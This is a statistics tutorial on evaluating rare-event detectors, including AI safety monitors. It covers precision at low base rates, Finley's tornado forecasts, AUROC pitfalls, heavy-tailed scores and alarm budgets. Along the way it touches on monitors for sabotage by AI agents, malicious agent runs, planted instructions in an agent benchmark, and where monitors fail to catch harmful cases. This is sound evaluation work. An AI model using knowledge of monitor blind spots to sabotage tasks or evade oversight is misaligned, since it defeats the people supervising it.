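# Evaluating rare-event detectors whose scores are skewed or heavy-tailed

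## Scores, thresholds and the four counts

A rare-event detector searches many cases for the few that are harmful. It gives each case a score, a number meant to rise with the chance of harm, and flags every case whose score passes a threshold. Tornado warnings and chemical plant alarms work this way. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) takes as its worked case a method of avalanche forecasting that finds the past days most like today and counts how many of them had an avalanche. That count is the score, and the forecaster predicts an avalanche if it reaches a set threshold. AI companies also run detectors over conversations. A detector that watches an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations is called a monitor.

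Detectors are harder to evaluate when harmful cases are rare. Measures that largely agree when half the cases are harmful can rank two detectors in opposite orders when only one case in a thousand is harmful. Most of these measures are computed from four counts, either at a single threshold or as the threshold varies.

### A million conversations

Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. The base rate p is the share of cases that are harmful, here 0.001.

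That figure is realistic, perhaps a little generous. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025 and found severe potential for "reality distortion" (the assistant confirms a user's delusions, for instance) in 0.076% of them, or about 1,140 conversations. That count itself came from a detector, in which a small model screened out irrelevant conversations and a larger one graded the rest for severity. The screen missed just over 10% of the conversations with any moderate or severe sign of trouble. Over 95% of the larger model's grades fell within one severity level of a human's, but an error of one level can move a conversation into or out of "severe".

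The base rate also depends on what counts as a case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. The base rate is therefore seven times as high for a detector that scores users as for one that scores messages. It also varies with the mix of traffic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some form of what they call disempowerment in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software.

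Back to the imaginary million. Let the monitor score each conversation from 0 to 100 and flag everything above 70. Once someone has established which conversations really were harmful, every case falls into one of four cells:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a = 800 (hits) | b = 9,990 (false alarms) | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | c = 200 (misses) | d = 989,010 (correct negatives) | 989,210 |
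| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The basic rates are ratios of these cells:

- Base rate: (a + c) / (a + b + c + d), here 0.1%.
- Recall, the share of harmful cases that the detector flags: a / (a + c), here 80%. Other names for it are true-positive rate and probability of detection.
- False-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags: b / (b + d), here 1%.
- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful: a / (a + b), here 7.4%.
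- Accuracy, or proportion correct: (a + d) / (a + b + c + d), here 98.98%.

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table, but precision is calculated from a row that spans both columns, so it changes with the base rate even when the detector stays the same. If the number of harmless conversations doubles, the monitor still catches 80% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest, but its false alarms double and precision falls from 7.4% to 3.8%. OpenAI illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, such a test would flag about 100 healthy people for every person who has the disease.

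### Moving the threshold

The 70 was a choice. Here is the same monitor at three thresholds, with invented but plausible counts:

| Flag above | Hits | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 99,900 | 95% | 10% | 0.9% | 90.01% |
| 70 | 800 | 9,990 | 80% | 1% | 7.4% | 98.98% |
| 90 | 500 | 999 | 50% | 0.1% | 33.4% | 99.85% |

Each row gives one operating point, the pair of recall and false-positive rate that the detector reaches at one threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing (0%, 0%) to the corner where it flags everything (100%, 100%). If a detector flagged cases at random, its curve would lie on the diagonal between these corners, because it would flag harmful and harmless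 cases at the same rate. A useful detector's curve bows above the diagonal, towards the corner with full recall and no false positives.

The area under this curve, the AUROC, compresses all the thresholds into one number. It has a second reading that is easier to hold on to. Draw one harmful case and one harmless case at random: the AUROC is the chance that the harmful one has the higher score. The textbook chapter *ROC Curves and AUC* writes it as

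AUROC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻),

where s⁺ is the score of the harmful case and s⁻ that of the harmless one, so that a tie counts for half. Take two harmful cases with scores 90 and 40, and three harmless ones with scores 70, 40 and 10. That makes six pairs. The 90 wins all three of its comparisons. The 40 loses to the 70, ties with the other 40 and beats the 10, for one and a half. The AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

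The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score or taking its logarithm would not change it. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, because the true positive rate is calculated only from harmful conversations and the false positive rate only from harmless ones. Connecting (0, 0), the three operating points above and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area of about 0.96. A monitor can therefore rank a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one about 96% of the time and still, at a threshold of 70, send its reviewers twelve false alarms for every hit.

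### Finley's tornadoes

In the table, accuracy rises as the monitor catches fewer harmful conversations. A monitor that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.9%, higher than in any row. Meteorologists encountered this problem in 1884.

Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had begun an experimental programme of tornado forecasts that March. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs how it worked. Twice a day, Finley used surface weather maps to declare conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the next 8 hours (16 for some of the May forecasts). A favourable forecast counted as correct if a funnel-shaped cloud appeared in the district during that period. Finley published the results in July, reporting percentages of correct forecasts above 95%.

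Murphy reprints the monthly totals, which determine the four counts. The "silent" column gives the accuracy of a forecaster who never predicts a tornado.

| Period | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | Accuracy | Silent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6 | 37 | 7 | 721 | 94.3% | 98.3% | 46% | 14% |
| April | 11 | 14 | 3 | 906 | 98.2% | 98.5% | 79% | 44% |
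| May, 8 hours | 8 | 2 | 6 | 542 | 98.6% | 97.5% | 57% | 80% |
| May, 16 hours | 3 | 19 | 7 | 511 | 95.2% | 98.1% | 30% | 14% |
| All | 28 | 72 | 23 | 2,680 | 96.6% | 98.2% | 54.9% | 28% |

Over the three months the base rate was 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%, and the false-positive rate was 72 in 2,752, or 2.6%. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions. This is now called the accuracy paradox. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed it out within two months, and Ebert and Milne quote an even earlier letter to *Science*, signed "G.", on how well "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could do by the same method.

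Finley's forecasts are correct in a + d cases. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado is correct in every case without one, which is b + d. That forecaster therefore does better than Finley whenever b is larger than a, that is, whenever false alarms outnumber hits and precision is below one half. The monthly rows are consistent with this, since Finley does better only in the 8-hour forecasts for May, where eight of his ten warnings came true. Precision above one half is hard to achieve when events are rare, so by this standard most useful detectors would do worse than one that never gives a warning.

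A formula from Flach (2007), in *UAI’07 tutorial on ROC analysis*, locates the fault. Accuracy is a weighted average of performance on the two columns:

accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − false-positive rate).

The weight on recall is the base rate. Perfect recall could add at most 1.8 percentage points to Finley's accuracy, and at most 0.1 of a point to that of the monitor with its thousand harmful conversations. Everything else is the handling of harmless cases. Accuracy can then rank forecasts in the wrong order for anyone who cares about the tornadoes: it puts the 8-hour forecasts for May above April's, though April's caught 11 tornadoes of 14 and May's caught 8 of 14. (With so few tornadoes, neither recall is a firm estimate of how Finley would have done in another year.)

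According to Murphy, Gilbert thought Finley had gone wrong by treating forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult. Errors in the two also have very different consequences. Ebert and Milne cite Murphy's 1991 remark that people generally regard a missed severe event as worse than a false alarm, so forecasters tend to predict such events too often. Finley predicted tornadoes roughly twice as often as they occurred, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre. His forecasts still did far better than chance. Issuing 100 tornado warnings at random would have produced about 1.8 hits on average, and Finley had 28. The replies to his paper produced the first skill scores, which subtract the performance expected by chance.

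Finley admitted that the truth column of his table was also weak, because his reports came from just over 800 stations, too few to cover the districts. If a tornado touched down unseen where he had forecast none, it was counted among the 2,680 correct negatives, and his true recall was lower than 54.9%. Any detector has this problem if its misses are found only when somebody happens to notice them.

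### What "hit rate" means

"Hit rate" has at least three meanings. Ebert and Milne list it among the common names for the proportion correct, but later in the same article use it for recall, as CAWCR does. Researchers who audit police searches use it for precision, the share of searches that turn up contraband, because they can't calculate recall. Police records show what officers found in the cars they searched, but nobody knows what was in the cars they waved on, so both counts for unsearched cars are missing. The operators of a monitor have the same problem if their reviewers read only flagged conversations.

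On Finley's table the "hit rate" is thus 96.6%, 54.9% or 28%, depending on whether the term means accuracy, recall or precision. "False alarm" is also ambiguous, and a vendor could truthfully report either of two figures for the same forecasts. CAWCR reports a false alarm ratio of 72%, the share of tornado forecasts that no tornado followed, or one minus precision. The false-positive rate is 2.6%.

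### Skewed and heavy-tailed scores

Everything so far depends on how many cases score above the threshold, and so on the shape of the score distribution. A normal distribution, or bell curve, is symmetric and thins out very fast away from its centre. Scores can instead be skewed, meaning that one side of the distribution stretches further than the other, as when most conversations score close to zero and a few score much higher. They can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values thin out slowly. The two properties are separate, since a symmetric distribution can have heavy tails on both sides.

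The standard example of a heavy tail is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a value x is

P(X > x) = k / x^ζ

for large x, with k a constant and ζ (zeta) the exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Gabaix (2016), in *Power Laws in Economics*, gives daily stock market movements as a case with an exponent of about 3. Under that law a movement of 10 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) is 125 times rarer than one of 2. Under a normal distribution it would be about 10²² times rarer, and nobody would ever see one. In a market of about 1,000 stocks, Gabaix notes, it happens just about every day.

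The number of false alarms a detector raises depends on the upper tail of the harmless scores. If the scores of the 999,000 harmless conversations are normally distributed, about 6,200 of them exceed a threshold set 2.5 standard deviations above their mean. Raising the threshold to 5 standard deviations cuts the expected number about 21,700-fold, to 0.3. If the tail instead follows a power law with exponent 3, measured from the same mean and starting from the same 6,200 false alarms, each doubling of the threshold divides the number by 2³ = 8, so about 775 remain at 5 standard deviations. To get down to 0.3, the operator would have to set the threshold at about 70 standard deviations, if the scale goes that high, and would miss every harmful conversation that scored below it.

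## Inspecting the score distributions before choosing a measure

Skew by itself does a detector no harm.

### What skew leaves unchanged

Taking the logarithm of every score leaves more than the AUROC unchanged. A threshold of 70 becomes a threshold of log 70, and the monitor flags exactly the same conversations as before. All four counts stay as they were, and so do recall, the false-positive rate and precision. The same goes for any strictly increasing transformation h, meaning one that never reverses the order of two scores or merges them into one. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) gives a short proof, which rests on the fact that in either class

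Pr(h(S) > h(t)) = Pr(S > t),

where S is the score and t the threshold. Running t over all its values produces the same ROC curve and the same curve of precision against recall. Other measures calculated from ranks stay the same too.

Measures that use the numerical values of the scores do change when every score s is replaced by eˢ. If harmless scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores with mean 1.81 and the same standard deviation, this replacement skews both distributions strongly to the right.

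| | Original scores | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Difference between the means | 1.81 | 8.43 |
| The same difference in pooled standard deviations (d′) | 1.81 | 0.89 |
| Pearson correlation, half the cases harmful | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Pearson correlation, one case in 1,000 harmful | 0.057 | 0.120 |

The third row shows d-prime (d′), a common measure of separation in psychology. The Pearson correlation is between the score and a label that equals 1 for harmful cases and 0 for harmless ones. The transformation halves d′, lowers the correlation in a balanced test set, and doubles the correlation in realistic traffic, even though the monitor can find the same conversations as before.

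Psychologists more often calculate d′ from a single operating point, as Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This version stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, but it can vary with the threshold. In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of memory experiments comparing two conditions in which people could tell old items from new equally well. The conditions differed only in how readily people answered "old", which amounts to a difference in threshold. Under most circumstances, tests using d′ and the other common measures showed a difference in memory more often than the 5% expected by chance.

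### The binormal model

Most formulas that link AUROC to recall assume the binormal model. *Assessing lung cancer progression and survival with infrared spectroscopy of blood serum* explains that this model requires only that some strictly increasing transformation make the harmful and harmless scores both normally distributed. The skewed scores in the table above therefore satisfy the model exactly.

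Let the harmful scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the harmless ones μ₀ and σ₀. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, give the curve and its area, here with a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ and b = σ₀/σ₁:

recall = Φ(a + b Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)),

AUROC = Φ(a / √(1 + b²)).

If the standard deviations are equal, then b = 1, a is the separation d, and the area reduces to Φ(d/√2). The √2 appears because the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean d and a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. An AUROC of 0.90 then corresponds to d = 1.81 and a recall of about 10% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

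People often quote this equal-variance version without checking the variances, but recall at strict thresholds depends heavily on them. With an AUROC of 0.90 and equal variances, recall at a 0.1% false positive rate is 10%. At the same AUROC, it rises to 46% if the harmful scores have twice the standard deviation of the harmless ones, and falls to 0.05% if they have half. That 0.05% is worse than flagging cases at random, because the highest scores are then more likely to come from harmless cases.

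*Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (Li and Yu, 2026) compares a group with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 with a group that has mean 1 and standard deviation 3, which gives an AUROC of 0.62. On the scale of verbal labels that Gneiting and Vogel propose, 0.62 is "weak" and 0.90 is "strong". Yet at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the weak detector has a recall of 24%, more than twice that of the equal-variance detector with an AUROC of 0.90.

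Unequal variances seem to be common in at least one field, memory research. *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?* reports a consistent finding there that strict thresholds yield more hits than the equal-variance model predicts. Levi and colleagues recommend a measure called dₐ, which allows for unequal variances. Under the binormal model, however, dₐ is a rescaled AUROC, √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC). It therefore equals 1.81 for all three spreads in the previous example, even though their recalls range from 0.05% to 46%. So dₐ can't help anyone choose a detector for a strict threshold, though it may well solve the memory researchers' problem.

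Plotting Φ⁻¹(recall) against Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) tests the equal-variance assumption. Under the binormal model, the points should fall on a straight line with slope b, which is 1 when the variances are equal. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* includes this plot for individual listeners, including one who met the assumption and another who clearly violated it.

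A good straight-line fit doesn't prove that the scores are normal, since other pairs of distributions can produce the same ROC curve. A line fitted to points with false-positive rates between 5% and 50% can also be badly wrong at 0.1%. When the variances are unequal, the fitted ROC curve has a "hook", a stretch that dips below the diagonal. The hook is at the strict-threshold end if the harmful scores have the smaller variance. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* cites an observation by Pan and Metz that fits to reliable data sets show no hooks, which suggests that many hooks come from the model and not from the detector.

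### Three detectors with an AUROC of 0.90

The harm can also come from outside the normal family. Here are three detectors with the same AUROC and very different upper tails.

In detector A, 80% of harmful cases outscore every harmless one, and the other 20% have scores distributed just like the harmless ones. A monitor that searches for the text of known attacks might behave roughly like this, since it would find copied attacks and be blind to new ones. A random harmful case beats a random harmless one for certain with probability 0.8, and otherwise half the time, so

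AUROC = 0.8 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.90.

The ROC curve rises vertically to 80% recall before the first false alarm, then follows recall = 0.8 + 0.2 × false-positive rate. Levi and colleagues describe a memory model with a similar structure, in which people either recollect an item outright or rely on a vaguer sense of familiarity.

Detector B is the equal-variance binormal model, with two normal distributions of standard deviation 1 whose means are 1.81 apart. Its ROC curve is recall = Φ(1.81 + Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)).

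Detector C has power-law tails. Let the chance that a harmless score exceeds x be x^(−ζ) for x of at least 1, and let harmful scores follow the same law multiplied by a constant m. A harmful score exceeds x when the original score exceeds x/m, so for x of at least m the chance is

(x/m)^(−ζ) = m^ζ × x^(−ζ).

Recall is therefore K times the false-positive rate, with K = m^ζ, until it reaches 100% at a false-positive rate of 1/K. The area under that curve is a triangle of 1/(2K) plus a rectangle of 1 − 1/K:

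AUROC = 1 − 1/(2K).

Setting this to 0.90 gives K = 5. With the exponent of 3 that Gabaix reports for stock movements, harmful scores would be 1.71 times as large as harmless ones. A score that adds up suspicious words over a whole conversation might resemble C if conversation lengths have a heavy tail and long harmless conversations also get high scores.

| False-positive rate | Recall of A | Recall of B | Recall of C |
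|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 83% | 100% |
| 10% | 82% | 70% | 50% |
| 1% | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 2.8% | 0.05% |

At a false-positive rate of 20%, C is the best of the three detectors, but at 10% it is already the worst. At 0.1%, each detector raises 999 false alarms on the million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. A finds 800 of the harmful conversations, B about 100 and C five.

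The d′ calculated from an operating point also does not compare the detectors reliably, because it can change with the operating point chosen. As the false-positive rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, d′ rises from 2.2 to 3.9 for A, falls from 1.3 to 0.5 for C, and stays at 1.81 for B.

Textbooks warn about this, usually with milder cases. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows two ROC curves with equal areas. When the false-positive rate must stay below 10%, one reaches a recall of 80% and the other only 50%. Rankings also reverse on real data. In a comparison of methods for finding anomalies in images, *Image Anomalies* (2018) found that a method by Davy and colleagues ranked second by area, behind one by Aiger and Talbot, but did better than it at very low false-positive rates. That was a single example, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how often.

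The ROC curves of A and C are mirror images about the line from the top left corner to the bottom right. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024) describes how reversing the direction of the scores and also swapping the two groups flips a curve this way and leaves its area unchanged. In C, 80% of harmless cases score below every harmful one, and the remaining 20% have the same distribution of scores as the harmful cases. C would therefore make an excellent first filter for clearing harmless conversations, but its scores can't help distinguish harmful from harmless among the conversations it can't clear.

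### The likelihood ratio decides

The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more probable that score is for a harmful case than for a harmless one. For continuous scores it is f₁(x)/f₀(x), where f₁ and f₀ are the densities of harmful and harmless scores. Lowering the threshold slightly raises recall in proportion to f₁ and the false-positive rate in proportion to f₀, so the slope of the ROC curve at that point is the likelihood ratio at the threshold, as Gneiting and Vogel note.

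In detector B the ratio at a score x is

exp(1.81x − 1.81²/2),

measuring x from the harmless mean. It is about 2 at the threshold that gives a false-positive rate of 10%, 13 at 1%, 52 at 0.1% and 164 at 0.01%, and it grows without limit. Raising the threshold keeps buying stronger evidence. In C the ratio is zero for scores below m and exactly 5 for every score above it. However high the operator sets the threshold, a flagged case is never more than five times as likely to arise from harm as from harmlessness, and so raising it makes the flags no more trustworthy. In A the ratio is infinite for the 80% of harmful cases in the clear and 0.2 everywhere else.

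Recall divided by the false-positive rate equals the average likelihood ratio among harmless cases that score above the threshold. This gives a quick way to test whether a target is feasible. For example, catching half of all harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires an average ratio of 500. If the ratio never exceeds K at any score, recall can't exceed K times the false-positive rate.

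*Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) sets out the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that ranking cases by their likelihood ratio gives the highest possible recall at every false-positive rate. C's score already ranks cases this way, so only other evidence about the conversation can improve C, not a different use of the score.

It would be wrong to conclude that heavy tails are bad in themselves. Li and Yu write about randomised experiments, but their mathematics applies here if "treated" becomes "harmful" and "control" becomes "harmless". They show that when both classes have power-law tails, recall at strict thresholds is approximately

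recall ≈ c × (false-positive rate)^γ,

where c is a constant and γ is the exponent of the harmful tail divided by that of the harmless tail. Equal exponents give γ = 1, which is detector C. If the harmful tail is heavier, γ is below 1 and recall falls more slowly than the false-positive rate. With exponents of 1/3 for harmful scores and 3 for harmless ones, and c = 1, the AUROC is again 0.90, but recall at 0.1% is 46%.

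A change of scale can also remove a heavy tail. Taking the logarithm of C's scores turns both power laws into exponential distributions, which are light-tailed, with the harmful one shifted to the right by log m. The ROC curve stays the same because it depends on how the two tails compare, which no increasing transformation can alter.

Heavy tails do hurt when harm adds a fixed amount to a noisy score. Tobaben, Jälkö and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, study attacks that try to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. For scores whose distribution has the same shape F in both classes, shifted upwards by d units of scale, they derive

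recall = 1 − F(F⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) − d).

With a normal F and d = 1.81, this is detector B. If F is instead the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has power-law tails with exponent 1, a shift of 6.16 gives an AUROC of 0.90 and a recall of 90% at a false-positive rate of 10%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall falls to 1.2%, and at 0.1% it is 0.102%, hardly better than chance. The likelihood ratio rises to about 40 at a score of 6.3 and then falls back towards 1, because a score of 300 is almost certainly due to noise in either class.

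To get a false-positive rate of 0.1% from this Cauchy detector, an operator could set the threshold so that 6% of harmless cases score above it, then flag one in 60 of the cases above it at random. That would catch 1.2% of harmful cases, twelve times as many as flagging only the highest scores. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the threshold falls, if and only if the probability of harm never drops as the score rises. Where the probability does drop, they describe a standard algorithm that pools neighbouring scores until it no longer does.

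### Plots to draw first

The first step is to plot a survival curve for each class, showing the share of cases that score above x against x on logarithmic axes. If scores can be negative or are probabilities, they can first be put through an order-preserving transformation, since only the order of the cases matters. Alternatively, the logarithmic scale can be used on the vertical axis only. A power law appears as a straight line with slope −ζ, while a normal distribution appears as a curve that falls more and more steeply. The vertical gap between the two curves is the logarithm of the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. In B the gap widens to the right. In C the lines are parallel and about 0.7 apart, because recall is 5 times the false-positive rate and log₁₀ 5 is about 0.7. In A the harmless curve ends at a score that 80% of harmful cases exceed.

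Next, draw the ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On an ordinary plot 10 centimetres wide, all false-positive rates below 0.1% share the first tenth of a millimetre. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) notes that security researchers often use a logarithmic horizontal axis for this reason. With both axes logarithmic, A is nearly flat and C has a slope of 1. B lies between them, with a slope of about 0.5 around a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Li and Yu estimate the slope by halving the false-positive rate α and seeing how much recall survives:

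γ̂ = [log recall(α) − log recall(α/2)] / log 2.

Starting from 0.1%, halving the false-positive rate costs A almost nothing, B about 31% of its recall and C half.

This estimate needs many harmful cases in the tail. With 1,000 harmful cases, C should have five above the 0.1% threshold and two or three above the 0.05% threshold. If the counts are five and four, γ̂ is 0.3, and if they are five and one, it is 2.3. Both results are quite possible, and they support opposite conclusions about which tail is heavier.

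Estimates of the tail exponents themselves are no steadier. A standard one, the Hill estimator, takes the k scores above some high cut-off u and computes

ζ̂ = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/u).

The standard error of ζ̂ is roughly ζ̂/√k, or 20% of the estimate when there are k = 25 harmful cases in the tail. An error that large can greatly change an extrapolation. For example, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% reduces predicted recall 40-fold if γ is 0.8 and 250-fold if γ is 1.2.

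The choice of u adds error that the standard error formula leaves out. If u is too low, the estimate includes the body of the distribution, where the power law doesn't hold, and if u is too high, few cases remain. Even a normal distribution can look like a power law over a short range, although the slope of its survival curve on logarithmic axes steepens from −4.7 at two standard deviations to −9.8 at three and −16.9 at four. It helps to plot ζ̂ for many values of u and look for a range where it is stable. If the estimate keeps rising with u, the tail is probably lighter than any power law.

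*Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to set thresholds that almost never miss a positive case. The theory guarantees that a suitable value exists for one of the method's settings, but according to the paper, choosing that value in practice is not straightforward. The method also assumes a light tail, because a heavy one might require a safety margin so wide that the classifier could not classify any case as negative. Both limitations are relevant to anyone setting a threshold from a fitted tail.

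### Scores that pile up at the end of the scale

All the invariance results require a strictly increasing transformation, and many detectors break this rule in their last step, sometimes just by rounding to two decimals. A language model classifier typically computes a logit, which has no upper limit, and then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Logits of 6 and 12 both round to a probability of 1.00, although the second may be far stronger evidence. Graders that score conversations from 0 to 10 can also give the same score to cases of different strength, and so can people. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* found that radiologists' confidence scores for bowel scans clustered at the extremes. It also notes that most papers citing the standard software for such studies don't report how the scores were distributed.

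Scores can also be close together without being tied. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (Tian, Qi et al., 2026) reports that anomaly detectors trained without labelled anomalies typically produce scores in a narrow, low range, where normal and anomalous cases overlap heavily. A small change in the data then moves many cases across a fixed threshold. Stretching the scale makes the scores easier to work with but leaves the overlap unchanged.

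Ties at the maximum score limit which false-positive rates a threshold can produce. Suppose that 0.4% of harmless conversations and 60% of harmful ones get the maximum score of 100. The strictest threshold that flags anything flags all of them, so no threshold has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Software that joins the points of the ROC curve with straight lines will still report a recall of 60% × 0.1/0.4 = 15% at that rate. The operator could achieve this only by flagging a random quarter of the conversations that scored 100.

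On logarithmic axes, that straight line has a slope of 1, like detector C's. The fixes differ, because C needs new evidence while a saturated monitor may only need its unrounded scores. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by counting how many harmless cases share the maximum score and, if the raw logits still exist, redrawing the curve from them.

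## Fixing an alarm budget and measuring recall at it

Of the three detectors with an AUROC of 0.90, A is by far the best at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but C is the best at 20%. Which comparison matters depends on how many false alarms somebody is prepared to read, and an evaluator can settle that before looking at any scores:

1. Work out how many flags the reviewers can handle and express it as a false-positive rate, α. This is the alarm budget.
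2. Score a benign pool, a sample of harmless cases, and set the threshold so that no more than a share α of the pool scores above it.
3. Freeze the threshold.
4. Apply it to harmful cases that played no part in building the detector. The share flagged is the recall at α.

### From reviewers to a false-positive rate

Suppose four reviewers can each read 100 flagged conversations a day, or 2,000 a week between them, and the monitor scores a million conversations a week. With N conversations and a base rate of p, the expected number of flags is

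N × [p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate].

Setting this equal to the number of reviews R and solving gives

false-positive rate = (R/N − p × recall) / (1 − p).

Nobody knows the recall yet. With p = 0.001, the reviewers can handle a false-positive rate of 0.1% if recall is 100% and 0.2% if recall is zero, so 0.1% is the cautious choice.

If there are more harmful cases than reviews, the formula gives a negative number at full recall. The reviewers might then do better to read each week's conversations from the highest score down until they run out of time. Their workload stays constant, but the threshold moves with the traffic, and a surge of harmless conversations with high scores can push harmful ones out of the queue.

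A budget also needs a unit. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives one audit per 10,000 actions, or a false-positive rate of 0.01%, as an example of a realistic budget for monitoring AI agents. The harmless trajectories (complete agent runs) in its experiment averaged 41 actions. If false alarms are independent, about 0.4% of harmless trajectories would contain at least one, roughly 40 times the rate per action. Redwood counts recall by trajectory, so a malicious run is caught if any of its actions scores above the threshold. Counting false positives by action and recall by trajectory makes sense when the auditing work depends on the number of actions checked and one catch exposes the whole run, but the resulting figures aren't comparable with those of a study that counts both rates by trajectory.

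Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the general relation. If a harmless task offers a monitor n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability f, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A monitor that stays within a 5% false-alarm budget on single messages may interrupt a much larger share of harmless tasks, because each message in a task can trigger an alarm. If each of n messages has a false-alarm probability f and the alarms are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f = 5%, that is 40% for ten messages and 64% for twenty. If the alarms are not independent, the probability can be anywhere from f to n × f, capped at 100%.

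### Setting the threshold and freezing it

The threshold is the score in position k + 1 when the m scores in the benign pool are sorted from highest to lowest, where k is α × m rounded down. The detector flags every case that scores strictly higher. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) uses a pool of 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and a budget of 1%, so k is 100 and the threshold is the 101st highest score.

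Because the detector fires only on scores strictly above the threshold, ties at the maximum score can make some budgets unattainable. If more than 100 of the 10,000 prompts share the top score, nothing exceeds the threshold and the detector never fires. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes and monitors for sabotage by AI agents, prints a dash for any monitor that never fires at a false-positive rate of 1%. Ties at the top score would produce that result.

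Near-tied scores can also make verdicts unstable and budgets hard to meet exactly. One of Karne's monitors was gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons through a written policy before giving a verdict. Its scores were so concentrated near 1 that the threshold for a 1% budget was within 10⁻⁸ of 1. Numerical noise decided some of the verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of requests changed verdict from one run to the next, so Karne took a majority vote over three runs. At looser budgets, clustered scores made the thresholds flag too few requests: the 5% threshold flagged only 4.0% of the pool, and the 10% threshold flagged 7.2%.

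Setting the threshold on the benign pool matches deployment, where an operator has to set it on past traffic and apply it to future traffic. Reading recall off the test set's ROC curve instead uses the test's own harmless cases to set the threshold. Gao froze thresholds before testing monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool returns planted instructions to an AI agent. The thresholds were meant to keep false alarms to 10% of harmless cases, but 18.7% to 20% of the test's 75 harmless cases triggered them. Gao calculated that the chance of sampling error alone producing a rate of at least 18.7% was below 1 in 500, so the harmless cases in the test probably differed from those used to set the threshold.

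A threshold set on one pool of ordinary chat can also produce a different false-positive rate on another. When Karne applied the WildChat thresholds to prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, each monitor flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of them instead of 1%. "Recall at 1%" is therefore incomplete without the name of the pool, and a careful evaluation also reports the frozen threshold's false-positive rate on fresh harmless cases.

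### Partial AUROC and logarithmic axes

Common choices of budget are 5%, 1% and 0.1%, though on the million conversations even 1% means about 10,000 false alarms.

Partial AUROC covers a range of budgets instead of one. It is the area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of α:

partial AUROC = ∫₀^α recall(f) df.

A perfect detector gets α and random flagging gets α²/2. For α = 1% those are 0.01 and 0.00005, which nobody finds easy to read, so researchers rescale the area. Dividing by α gives the mean recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to α. Another version puts chance at 0.5 and perfection at 1, as for the ordinary AUROC:

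½ × [1 + (partial AUROC − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)].

For the three detectors with an AUROC of 0.90, and α = 1%, the versions look like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial AUROC | 0.0080 | 0.0021 | 0.00025 |
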